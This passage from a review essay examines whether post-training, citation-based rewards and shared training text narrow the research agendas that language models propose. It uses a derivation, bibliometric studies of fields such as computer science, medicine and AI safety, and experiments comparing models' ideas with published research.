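Here *M* is the answer's real merit, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. The last term is noise that depends only on the request.

Post-training looks for a new model *P* that earns high ratings without moving too far from the original. The standard objective is

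$$\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P \,\|\, P_0\right)$$

The second term is a penalty for departing from the original model, and β sets its strength. This problem has a known exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*R*/β). Putting the biased rating into that solution produces a factor of exp(α log *P*<sub>0</sub> / β), which is the same as *P*<sub>0</sub> raised to the power α/β. The noise is equal for all answers to one request, so it cancels. The result is

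$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \cdot e^{M(x,y)/\beta}$$

The power γ equals 1 + α/β, so it is above one if raters put any positive weight on familiarity. Among answers of equal merit, the second factor is constant, so post-training raises the original probabilities to the power γ. The algebra is sound, and it doesn't depend on careless raters or a faulty training method, since even a perfect estimate of what raters want would include their taste for the familiar.

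Suppose γ is 2 and a model starts with the field's shares. One round of post-training squares them. If a developer then trained a new model entirely on the first model's output and repeated the post-training, the shares would be squared again. Zhang and colleagues derive the effect of only one round, so the last row of the table extends their result.

| Stage | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Normalized entropy |
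|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.82 |
| After one round | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.54 |
| After a second round on the model's own output | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.21 |

The table assumes that ideas on all three topics have equal merit. If raters thought ideas about C were better, the exponential factor would counteract the bias, and a large enough difference would cancel it. The table also assumes no new human work enters the second round. If half of the new training text came from researchers who still divided their attention 60/30/10, C's share after the second round would be 0.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With the same mixture in every later round, it would level off at about 0.4 percent instead of falling towards zero.

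A less obvious assumption is that the topics are about equally varied. The formula applies to single answers, and each topic contains many. A's 60 percent might be spread over 600 ideas with a probability of 0.1 percent each, B's 30 percent over only 30 ideas at 1 percent each, and C's 10 percent over 100 ideas. Squaring these probabilities gives B 81 percent of the proposals and A only 16, because B's individual ideas were more typical. So a preference for the familiar concentrates a model on its most typical answers, and it amplifies the most common topic only if that topic's ideas are about as repetitive as those of the others. Otherwise, the model is likely to converge on a stock idea from a smaller topic.

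The derivation also assumes that the model used to measure familiarity is the one that training on ratings starts from. These are often different models, because developers usually train on example answers first. Familiar answers still gain probability in that case, but the new probabilities are no longer an exact power of the old ones.

### How strong is the preference?

Zhang and colleagues measured the preference in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. They estimated α at 0.57 when they used one base model (a model that has had no post-training) to measure familiarity, and at 0.65 when they used another. An answer's chance of being rated the more helpful of the two rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its familiarity went from one standard deviation below average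 to one above. In four other sets of ratings, raters chose the more familiar answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those sets, so replacing human raters with a model may not remove the bias.

These figures support a positive α, but putting them into the formula would give the wrong γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from an answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, so γ would be about 1.03 if β is 0.1 and about 1.29 if β is 0.01. The power of 2 in the table is only an illustration.

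Two equally correct answers may still differ in merit. The more familiar one may also be clearer, and a rater who calls it more helpful could be right. The ratings cover general requests and summaries, where "familiar" may describe the phrasing more than the subject. A rater could prefer a conventionally written proposal without caring whether its topic is common.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

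Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with later versions of itself. Zhang and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They asked each version for poems and scored the variety from 0 to 100 percent, using the distances between embeddings. The base model scored 45.4 percent, the version fine-tuned on example answers scored 20.8 percent, and the version then trained on preferences scored 10.8 percent.

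Post-training as a whole clearly narrowed the range of this model's poems. But the larger drop in percentage points came before preference training, while the model was learning to imitate example answers, so the formula can't account for it. In relative terms the two stages look similar, since each roughly halved the score. A developer who corrected only the raters' bias would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

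The drop during fine-tuning may not be typical, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce answers more varied than the target, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety toward the target, depending on the model and the data. There is more agreement about preference training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of post-training data, describes the usual objectives as concentrating probability on a narrow set of preferred answers.

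None of this evidence concerns research proposals. An experimenter could extend it by collecting research ideas from a base model and its post-trained versions, sorting them by topic and comparing each set with the training text. Because a base model continues documents and doesn't reliably follow instructions, the experimenter would have to prompt it with something like the opening of a grant application, and use the same opening for the later versions to keep the comparison fair. If preference for the familiar causes amplification, each topic's share of the base model's ideas should be close to its share of the training text, and the largest topics' shares should grow after preference training.

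### Similar training text across companies

Companies probably train their models on much of the same public text, since they can all access the same web pages and open papers. This could help explain why Bisht and colleagues found similarities between hypotheses from different providers' models.

Shared training text makes models' overall distributions of topics alike, but it makes their individual proposals more alike than researchers' only if something also concentrates those distributions. If two models both propose topics in the proportions 60/30/10, they will pick the same topic 46 percent of the time, as will two researchers chosen at random from a field with those proportions. Squaring the proportions once and rescaling them to total 100 percent would raise the models' rate of agreement to 65 percent.

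Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models from four families about 155 topics and broke the answers into 70 million factual claims. On topics specific to one country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. Different companies' models therefore seem to share an emphasis on knowledge written in English, as one would expect if English dominates all their training text. The study concerns facts, but an agenda for research on, say, local crop diseases could inherit the same emphasis.

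Models from different companies may propose similar ideas for reasons other than shared training text. The companies' raters may have similar tastes, and some developers train models on the output of other companies' models. In experiments like those of Bisht and colleagues, every model also reads the same paper before answering, which could make their ideas more alike. An experimenter could separate the effects of training text and post-training by training a model on each of the four combinations of two bodies of text and two sets of ratings. If models with the same text and different ratings produced more similar ideas than models with the same ratings and different text, the text would be the stronger cause.

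Both Zhang and colleagues and Wright and colleagues tested existing models without altering a training corpus. Whether anyone has retrained a model on altered text and measured the effect on its research proposals still needs checking. Without such an experiment, the evidence that models inherit their agendas specifically from the literature is indirect.

### Search results that put well-cited papers first

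A system that looks up papers before proposing an idea can narrow its agenda even if the underlying model is perfectly balanced. If topics A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of a field's papers, eight papers chosen at random would include nothing on C about 43 percent of the time. If the system always takes the eight most cited papers and the most cited paper on C ranks ninth, C will be missing every time. Everyone who enters the same query into the same search tool will get the same omission, whichever company's model they use. Ranking by citations should therefore amplify well-cited topics and make proposals from people who share a search tool more alike.

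The evidence so far is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, supplying papers reduced variety within a single set of papers but usually increased it across many sets. Wright and colleagues found that supplying models with web search results increased the variety of their factual claims, with larger increases for some countries, such as the United States, where the search results were more varied. Retrieval can evidently widen a model's output when the sources are broad, though neither result shows which topics gained. Wang and colleagues' design is right for isolating this cause, but someone would still have to sort the resulting ideas by topic and compare each topic's share with its share of the field.

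### Training a model to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately make popularity a goal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, whereas nobody intends this in the mechanisms described so far. They do so because they see citations as a record of a research community's verdict. They want to teach models research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, and they define an idea's potential impact as the number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. By this definition, an excellent answer to a question that only thirty people study has little potential impact.

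Scientific Judge is a model trained to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. Its training data are 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by subfield and date, in which one paper has at least eight more citations than the other and the gap is at least 30 percent of the higher count. A second model, Scientific Thinker, receives a recent, highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training then makes Scientific Thinker more likely to produce winning ideas.

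Judge's strongest version agreed with the citation counts on 82.7 percent of test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. It learned more than how to recognize a fashionable topic or a famous laboratory, because the improvement persisted when both papers came from the same academic or had very similar subjects. But Judge can still reward popular topics when the ideas differ in subject. In one published example, it favours a paper partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms are a more enduring topic than synthetic data.

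Matching papers by subfield prevents a large field from beating a small one just because it has more people to cite its papers. It doesn't remove the same advantage among topics within a subfield, where papers on a question that hundreds of people study will usually collect more citations than papers on one that ten people study. Physics also supplies 83 percent of the training pairs, while economics, quantitative biology, statistics and a few other areas together supply 2 percent. Judge may therefore have learned mostly what impact means in physics.

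It is unknown whether this makes Thinker's agenda narrower. A preference for the familiar raises probabilities to a power, whereas a citation reward shifts probability towards whatever Judge predicts will attract citations, which could include a neglected topic that looks about to grow. The reward amplifies existing emphases only if predicted citations mostly track a topic's present size. Convergence is a more obvious risk, because every developer who trained on citations would be pushing towards nearly the same target. The reward also does nothing to discourage repetition. Thinker's ideas are compared only with other ideas for the same starting paper, so it could win every comparison by proposing the same fashionable method for a thousand different papers.

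Tong and colleagues' main results are about quality. A panel of three other language models preferred the larger Thinker's ideas to those of the same model before training in 81.5 percent of cases. When an untrained version of Judge supplied the rewards, Thinker still won 73.0 percent, so most of its advantage over an even 50 percent didn't depend on citations. Both versions of Thinker already exist, and sorting their ideas by topic would show whether the one that learned from citations covers a narrower range.

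Training on expert opinion instead of citations might change less than one would hope. Judge, trained only on citations, also picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs from a leading machine-learning conference. Most of those pairs matched a very highly rated paper with a very poorly rated one, so the result is little evidence about close calls. At the extremes, though, reviewers seem to favor much the same qualities that attract citations.

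Other projects, including *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026), try to model the taste of individual researchers. A model fitted to one researcher should reproduce her emphases and blind spots. It would not broaden her own agenda, but models fitted to different researchers would at least differ in their emphases.

### The argument from breadth of reading

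Even if all of these mechanisms operate, a model might still be less parochial than the people who use it. Tong and colleagues point out that even experienced researchers know only a few specialties, because there is too much to learn. A model is trained on text from far more fields than any researcher could read. It might suggest a statistical method that is routine in astronomy to an ecologist who has never heard of it. Feng and Liu list convergent thinking among the dangers of research with AI agents, but they also count easier work across disciplines among the benefits.

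Some of Tong and colleagues' results support this. When they trained Judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy also rose in mathematics, physics and the other fields, from 69.7 to 76.4 percent overall for the larger model. This is evidence that judgment learned in one field transfers to others, but a system could still propose work in only a few fields even if its judge recognizes good work in many.

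Wright and colleagues measured variety as an effective number of distinct claims. For most model families, it rose over three years of releases, but every system still produced less varied claims than the top 40 pages of a web search on the same topic. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, even though they can usually store more of their training data, so storing more knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model's output more varied.

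The breadth argument is strongest for one person working alone and weaker for a whole field. Sourati and colleagues similarly note that a model can simulate more perspectives than any individual, but perhaps fewer than a real group holds. If ten specialists from ten fields each propose a project from their own field, their proposals cover ten fields. If all ten consult a model that draws most of its suggestions from three fields, each may learn of something new, yet the group's proposals may cover fewer fields. A similar effect has appeared in fiction writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 finding by Doshi and Hauser that AI could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. An experiment on research ideas would therefore have to measure breadth both for each researcher and for the whole group.

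## What large studies of published papers show about emphasis and narrowing

A model can inherit an emphasis only if the literature already has one. Several teams have analyzed millions of papers to measure how researchers distribute their attention, and some have also looked for changes since scientists began using AI.

### Computer science after the Transformer

Systems that automate machine-learning research, such as the AI Scientist, work within the computer science literature. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7,180,635 English-language papers in that field from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive keywords, words that occur often in that abstract and seldom in others. For each year they then calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality,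 to show how unequally attention was divided among keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 as attention concentrates on a single keyword.

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 through the rise of the web and deep learning's first big success in 2012. It rose to 0.33 within eight years of the 2017 introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For scale, four keywords with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent have a coefficient of 0.25, while shares of 47, 30, 15 and 8 percent give 0.33. The field has far more than four keywords, but the example suggests a clear shift that still leaves plenty of variety.

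Growth alone probably doesn't explain the rise. A larger field acquires more rare keywords, which could push the coefficient up, but computer science was also growing before 2017, and the coefficient hardly moved then. Papers written with the help of chatbots can't have started the rise, because ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022.

AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 percent to over 55 percent between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues also assigned every author in every active year to AI, systems or theory, and counted 918,862 changes of subfield. Of these, 53.8 percent were moves into AI and at most 46.2 percent were moves out, so AI gained more people than it lost through these moves. The people who moved were typically in mid-career and fairly well established, so other subfields were losing experienced researchers.

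Lu and colleagues argue that this concentration uses up the variety of ideas a field needs for its next breakthrough. To test this, they treat each noun in the abstracts as an idea. They count an idea as new when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as no longer active after three years without meeting that standard. The number of new ideas surged after 2012 and again after 2017, but fell back each time. The number of active ideas also fell below the level projected from a growth curve, more sharply after the Transformer than after 2012.

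This part of the study is less convincing, because nouns are a rough measure of ideas. "Attention" and "diffusion" took on new meanings in machine learning, and a count of new nouns would miss both. Researchers may also be right to concentrate on a method that works. Lu and colleagues grant that concentration can be efficient, and say that too little time has passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion about language models.

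Lu and colleagues also simulate a reviewing rule that could narrow a field. Several large conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers, to cope with the number of submissions. The simulation has 100 scientists, five of whom each submit about ten times as many papers as the others. At those rates, the strongest version of the rule gives the five about a third of the reviewing, up from a twentieth without it. The five favour papers close to their own work, so the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. Lu and colleagues set the simulation's parameters by hand and present it only as proof that the effect is possible. It is still a good illustration of mobilization of bias, because the rule sounds fair and nobody in the simulation is trying to exclude a topic.

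The narrowing matters for models partly because the field keeps growing. Recent years contribute more papers than early ones, so they carry more weight in a model trained on everything since 1990. Even if the model reproduced the topics in its training text exactly, its proposals would lean towards the narrower years after 2017. It would then seem to amplify the narrowing when compared with an average that weights every year equally.

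### What AI safety papers are about

Developers have also begun to use agents for research on AI safety, which has a much younger literature. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, of which 2,182 concerned safety. Three of the study's 19 subfields account for 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended).

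| Subfield | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
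| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Seven other subfields | 81 | 3.7% |

If a model reproduced these shares, 1,000 of its safety proposals would include about 349 on interpretability, six on scheming and one on control, which aims to keep an AI system from causing harm even if the system is trying to. A user who asked for 20 proposals would probably get none on scheming or control.

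A subject's share of papers can fall even when the number of papers on it doesn't. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, had six papers in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the subfield almost disappeared, but that is true only of its share. A model that learned from frequencies would still propose such work much less often if trained on the 2025 papers than if trained on the 2020 papers.

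The count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Companies often describe tests for dangerous capabilities in documents they release with a model, so the 11 conference papers on that subject probably understate how much of this testing is done. Much of this other material is on the web, where developers collect training text. The shares in the table, though a fair guide to conferences, are therefore a poorer guide to what a model has learned about AI safety.

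The definition of safety also affects the result. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, using a narrow definition focused on highly capable systems. Other researchers had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition that includes robustness and verification. Only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers they labelled as safety fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class, so the 72 percent figure might be quite different under the broader definition.

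Silva and Oduro's main concern is that safety research leaves out race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention it, and none names Black communities. They concede that this is partly a result of their own definition, which assigns most research on social bias to ethics. So they also checked how authors described racial harm in papers of every class. Of 254 papers focused on race, three used the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that toxic-language classifiers, which developers use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English.

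This resembles what Schattschneider described, since the boundary of the term "AI safety" draws attention to some harms and leaves others to a neighbouring field. Silva and Oduro trace the omission to the intellectual origins of the safety movement, but a count of abstracts can't confirm or refute that explanation. A model could inherit the boundary whatever its origin. If someone asks it for ideas in AI safety, it may leave out the harm that toxicity classifiers do, because papers on that harm seldom use the word "safety". Asking the same model how such classifiers might go wrong would show whether it lacks the topic or only associates it with a different label.

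Convenience may also explain some of the pattern. About 94 percent of the safety papers use automated metrics, while 1.1 percent study people and 0.8 percent draw on systems in use. A researcher can score a model on a benchmark without recruiting anyone or asking a company for access.

### Topics with plenty of data

Hoelzemann and colleagues found that the streetlight effect can mislead even well-funded researchers in the search for genetic targets. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues found signs of the same effect in how natural scientists use AI. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A classifier that read titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 percent, as work that used AI.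 AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders, but the amount of available data appeared to be a major factor.

Little of this AI proposes research questions. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in measurements or images. Large language models are also on the list, but they have been useful for only the last few of the 45 years. A geologist who trains a neural network to classify satellite images has chosen the question herself. If she chose it because a million labelled images were available, the streetlight effect came from the tool's need for data.

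To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew repeated samples of papers in each discipline, found the centre *c* of each sample, and measured the distance from the centre to the most remote paper. For *n* papers with embeddings *p*, this "knowledge extent" is

$$\mathrm{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

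The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The figure is a difference in distance, not a count of topics, although the study's abstract describes it as a shrinkage in the volume of topics that scientists study. Each sample's extent also depends on a single outlying paper. The entropy of the papers' distribution, which draws on every paper in the sample, was also lower for AI papers.

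Adding a narrow set of AI papers to a broader literature doesn't by itself make science as a whole narrower. The total range shrinks only if scientists who took up AI would otherwise have worked on more remote topics. That is plausible because the rewards are large. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

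Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers citing the same original paper cite each other, which they call follow-on engagement. It was 22 percent lower when the original paper used AI. They conclude that AI papers gather "lonely crowds" around popular problems, with many people working in parallel and few building on one another's work.

Another of their results allows a more favorable interpretation of the low engagement. On average, an AI paper and the papers that cite it covered a range 3.46 percent wider than a paper without AI and the papers that cite it. Dermatologists and geologists who cite the same method for classifying images, for example, have little reason to cite each other. In that case, low engagement is a sign that the method is useful in many fields. Each explanation could be true of different papers, and sorting the citations by purpose (borrowing a method or answering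 the same question) would help to separate them.

### Whole fields before and after 2022

A different approach is to compare entire fields before and after language models became widely available. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, did this with the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They represented each paper by its scientific terms and their frequencies, then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers from the same field and year. For papers in which term *t* has the shares *P* and *Q*, the distance is

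$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2 \frac{P_t}{M_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2 \frac{Q_t}{M_t}}, \qquad M_t = \frac{P_t + Q_t}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they have no terms in common. If two papers each used two terms equally often and had one term in common, the distance would be about 0.71. Real papers overlap much less, so the averages are close to 1 and even important changes look tiny. The average distance changed each year as follows.

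| Field | Yearly change, 2015 to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.00186 | −0.00113 |
| Mathematics | −0.00016 | +0.00025 |
| Physics | −0.00027 | −0.00012 |
| Health sciences | −0.00018 | −0.00066 |
| Life sciences | −0.00015 | −0.00052 |

Physics and mathematics barely changed. Computer science was already becoming more uniform in 2015 and continued to do so, though more slowly after 2022. As attention in the field shifted, "large language models" rose from outside the 1,000 most common terms in 2015 to 21st in 2025, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th. Lu and colleagues also found that computer science narrowed before chatbots could have caused it. The two studies differ on when the narrowing began, but Bekkerman and colleagues' data start only two years before the Transformer, too late to test for a break in 2017.

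The health and life sciences are harder to interpret because standard wording made the drop in topic diversity after 2022 look much sharper than it was. More journals were requiring passages such as licence notices, conflict-of-interest statements and lists of who did what, which made papers on unrelated subjects look alike. Bekkerman and colleagues found that removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline. The table gives the corrected figures.

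Even so, the yearly decline in both fields was more than three times as fast after 2022 as before. Neither change was statistically significant by the study's threshold. For the health sciences, a second test favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025. The change in the health sciences became significant when they put the break at 2023 instead of 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to the time that biomedical papers take to appear. But one would also expect such a delay if language models had begun to affect health research in late 2022.

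The researchers suspect that boilerplate they missed accounts for the remaining decline. The filter could also have removed too much, because its list includes "study design" and "statistical analysis", which scientists use to describe their research. If health researchers were converging on a few designs, deleting those phrases would hide some of that convergence. The evidence therefore supports the study's title well for physics and mathematics, but testing it for the health sciences requires more than three years of data after 2022.

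### More varied citations

Evidence about scientists who use language models is more hopeful. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2026) describes a study that Kusumegi and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The study found that adopting language models was associated with a 23.7 to 89.3 percent increase in manuscripts, depending on the scientist's field and background. Adopters also cited more varied earlier work, including books and newer, less-cited documents.

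AIChE reports that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real, so invented references didn't produce this result. The finding is evidence against the worry that models always recommend the same famous papers. It also fits with the variety Wang and colleagues found in ideas drawn from many sets of papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues' finding that citations to AI papers are concentrated on a few of them. Hao and colleagues counted the citations that AI papers receive, while Kusumegi and colleagues looked at the citations that users of language models make. Varied citations also don't guarantee varied questions. A scientist could find an obscure book with a chatbot's help and cite it in the introduction to another paper on a popular topic.

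### Fewer reports of no effect

A literature can narrow by reporting fewer kinds of result, as well as by covering fewer topics. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analysed 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They used a classifier to check every sentence of each abstract for null claims, which are statements that there is no effect, relationship or difference. On average, 74 percent of papers in medicine and 77 percent in social science had no null claims in their abstracts.

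The share had been falling before ChatGPT, perhaps because more scientists were registering their plans in advance and taking failed replications seriously. After November 2022 it rose in both fields, with a larger rise in medicine, where AI is more common. Bao and colleagues conclude that language models suppress null claims.

The speed of the change suggests that models altered how abstracts are worded rather than which questions scientists study. A medical study can take years from question to publication, so most 2023 papers must have addressed questions chosen before ChatGPT existed. If models were leading scientists away from null hypotheses, the effect on published papers should build up slowly. But models can change the wording of an abstract immediately. If a chatbot edits "we found no difference between the groups" into "outcomes were comparable", a classifier may miss the null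 claim, although the finding is the same. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 common words became significantly more frequent in papers after 2022, so changes in wording are widespread.

Reading a sample of full papers would help to settle this. If the results tables contain as many null findings as before and only the abstracts have changed, the models have affected writing. If the null findings have gone from the tables too, scientists are either asking different questions or not publishing some of their results.

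The loss would be harmful in either case. Suppose that five studies test a useless treatment and estimate its effect at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 0, which is correct. If only the studies with positive estimates are published, the average is 1.5 and the treatment seems to work. If the true effect were 10, all five studies would find a benefit, so this filter would hardly change the average. Bao and colleagues build a simulation on the same principle and find that small effects, the most common kind, are distorted most. Their simulated field ends with a net knowledge score of 0.76 when null results survive and 0.47 when AI suppresses them. Those scores depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't estimate the damage to any real field.

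The newer abstracts contain fewer null claims, so models trained on them could propose even fewer null hypotheses than earlier models. This could happen even if only the wording of abstracts had changed, because models learn from the wording.

Bao and colleagues also measured the spread of topics and found that in medicine it first widened after language models arrived, then narrowed. Like Hao and colleagues, they used embeddings, but they averaged all papers' distances from the centre of the field instead of taking the distance of the most remote paper. An average is less sensitive to outliers, but it can fall without any loss at the edges if a field adds many papers near its centre.

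### Why the findings differ

Most of these results can be true together. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, while Bekkerman and colleagues averaged over everything in a field. An average over a whole field is poor at detecting a change in a minority of its papers. If 0.75 percent of papers use AI, only about one random pair in 18,000 consists of two AI papers, and those pairs could be far more alike than others without visibly changing the average. Even if a fifth of papers used AI, only 4 percent of pairs would be two AI papers. If each of those pairs were 5 percent closer together, the average distance would fall by just 0.2 percent. A flat trend in physics therefore doesn't show that physicists who use AI study as wide a range of topics as those who don't.

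The studies also differ in what they count as AI use. Hao and colleagues count a paper as using AI if its title or abstract indicates an AI method, so a biologist who gets every hypothesis from a chatbot and never mentions it counts as a non-user. Kusumegi and colleagues studied scientists who had adopted language models, many of whom may only want help with their English. Bekkerman and colleagues and Bao and colleagues report trends without separating users from non-users, so other events after 2022, including the end of the pandemic, could have contributed to those trends.

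The studies overlap only partly in the fields and periods they cover. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, where Bekkerman and colleagues found the clearest decline. Most of the AI papers in Hao and colleagues' study also come from the decades of older analytical tools, whereas anyone studying language models has only three years of publications to work with. The hardest disagreement to resolve is over medicine, where Bao and colleagues found a contraction and Bekkerman and colleagues found mostly standard wording. Bekkerman and colleagues compared terms in the full text of open-access papers, while Bao and colleagues used embeddings. If these embeddings came only from titles and abstracts, as in Hao and colleagues' study, licence notices are unlikely to explain Bao and colleagues' result. Running both measures on the same medical papers would show how much of the disagreement comes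 from the method.

The three studies that report a narrowing are also less independent than they seem. The sociologist James Evans co-authored all three, and Bao and colleagues used Hao and colleagues' AI detector and their approach to measuring breadth. That isn't a reason to reject the findings, but an error in the shared methods could affect more than one study. This makes Bekkerman and colleagues' separate finding of a decline in computer science valuable.

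None of the studies identifies a model's training data as a cause, and each pattern has at least one explanation that doesn't involve training data. The Transformer's success gave computer scientists good reason to work on AI, and pattern-finding tools need data regardless of what text language models are trained on. To show that training data contributed, a study would have to establish that models influenced which questions scientists chose and that the models' suggestions followed the balance of their training text.

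Comparing scientists who use different models could test whether they inherit emphases from training text. If they do, those who rely on a model whose text ends in 2023 should lean towards topics that were popular by then and be slow to take up later ones. Their choices should shift when they switch to a model with newer text. Published papers rarely record which model an author consulted or what the author asked, so a researcher would need the conversations themselves. These would also contain the suggestions that scientists rejected, which never appear in print.

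## Experiments that compare models' research ideas with researchers' own

By prompting a model themselves, experimenters can be sure which research ideas came from it and can compare those ideas with researchers' own.

The first large experiments judged ideas one at a time. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing. According to Chen and colleagues, the model's ideas seemed highly novel, though often less feasible or well grounded than the researchers' own. Si and colleagues also noticed that the model produced many near-duplicates when they asked for large numbers of ideas. Their 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, compared the results when people carried out ideas from both sources. The models' early advantage narrowed, as Zhong, Xu and colleagues note in *IdeaTaste*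 (2026).

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to an open-ended request are very similar to each other and to other models' answers. A proposal to combine two methods can look original to a reviewer who hasn't seen the many similar ones. Three experiments from 2026 therefore compare whole sets of models' ideas with what researchers published.

### The same papers for researchers and models

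About half of Chen and colleagues' 11,683 papers came from machine learning and half from the natural sciences. A language model summarised each paper's central idea as a motivation and a method, then identified the earlier papers that had probably led to it, about six on average. Nine models from five families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, each wrote one new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. Because researchers and models start from the same papers, differences in topic matter much less than usual, and the comparison is mostly of what each does with them.

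Another model then sorted the ideas by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. The motivations were a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, missing evidence, a need to connect separate literatures, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources. One of the method categories was synthesis, which means combining or unifying existing work.

| Measure | Published papers | Nine models |
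|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate literatures | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy of motivations | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |
| Distance from the papers, motivations | – | 0.35–0.52 |
| Distance from the papers, methods | – | 0.21–0.39 |

Even the model closest to the researchers would have to change the motivation of about 35 percent of its ideas to match them. The gap is wider in machine learning than in the natural sciences. In machine learning, connecting literatures motivates 14.0 percent of the papers' ideas and 58.7 to 82.3 percent of the models', compared with 10.2 percent and 24.3 to 54.2 percent in the natural sciences. The models' tendency to connect literatures could also have the most influence in machine learning, because most automated research systems work on that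 field.

Chen and colleagues reduced each idea from the papers and from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to one sentence and looked at the main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2 percent of the models' sentences and 2.4 percent of the researchers', while "replace" was the main verb in 0.9 percent of the models' and 9.1 percent of the researchers'. So when part of a method works badly, models are more likely than researchers to add something to it rather than take it out.

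Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the researchers' for identifying a precise problem and avoiding stock phrases, yet nearly half of them set out to connect separate literatures, so poor quality doesn't explain the pattern. Someone reading these ideas one at a time might find nothing wrong with them.

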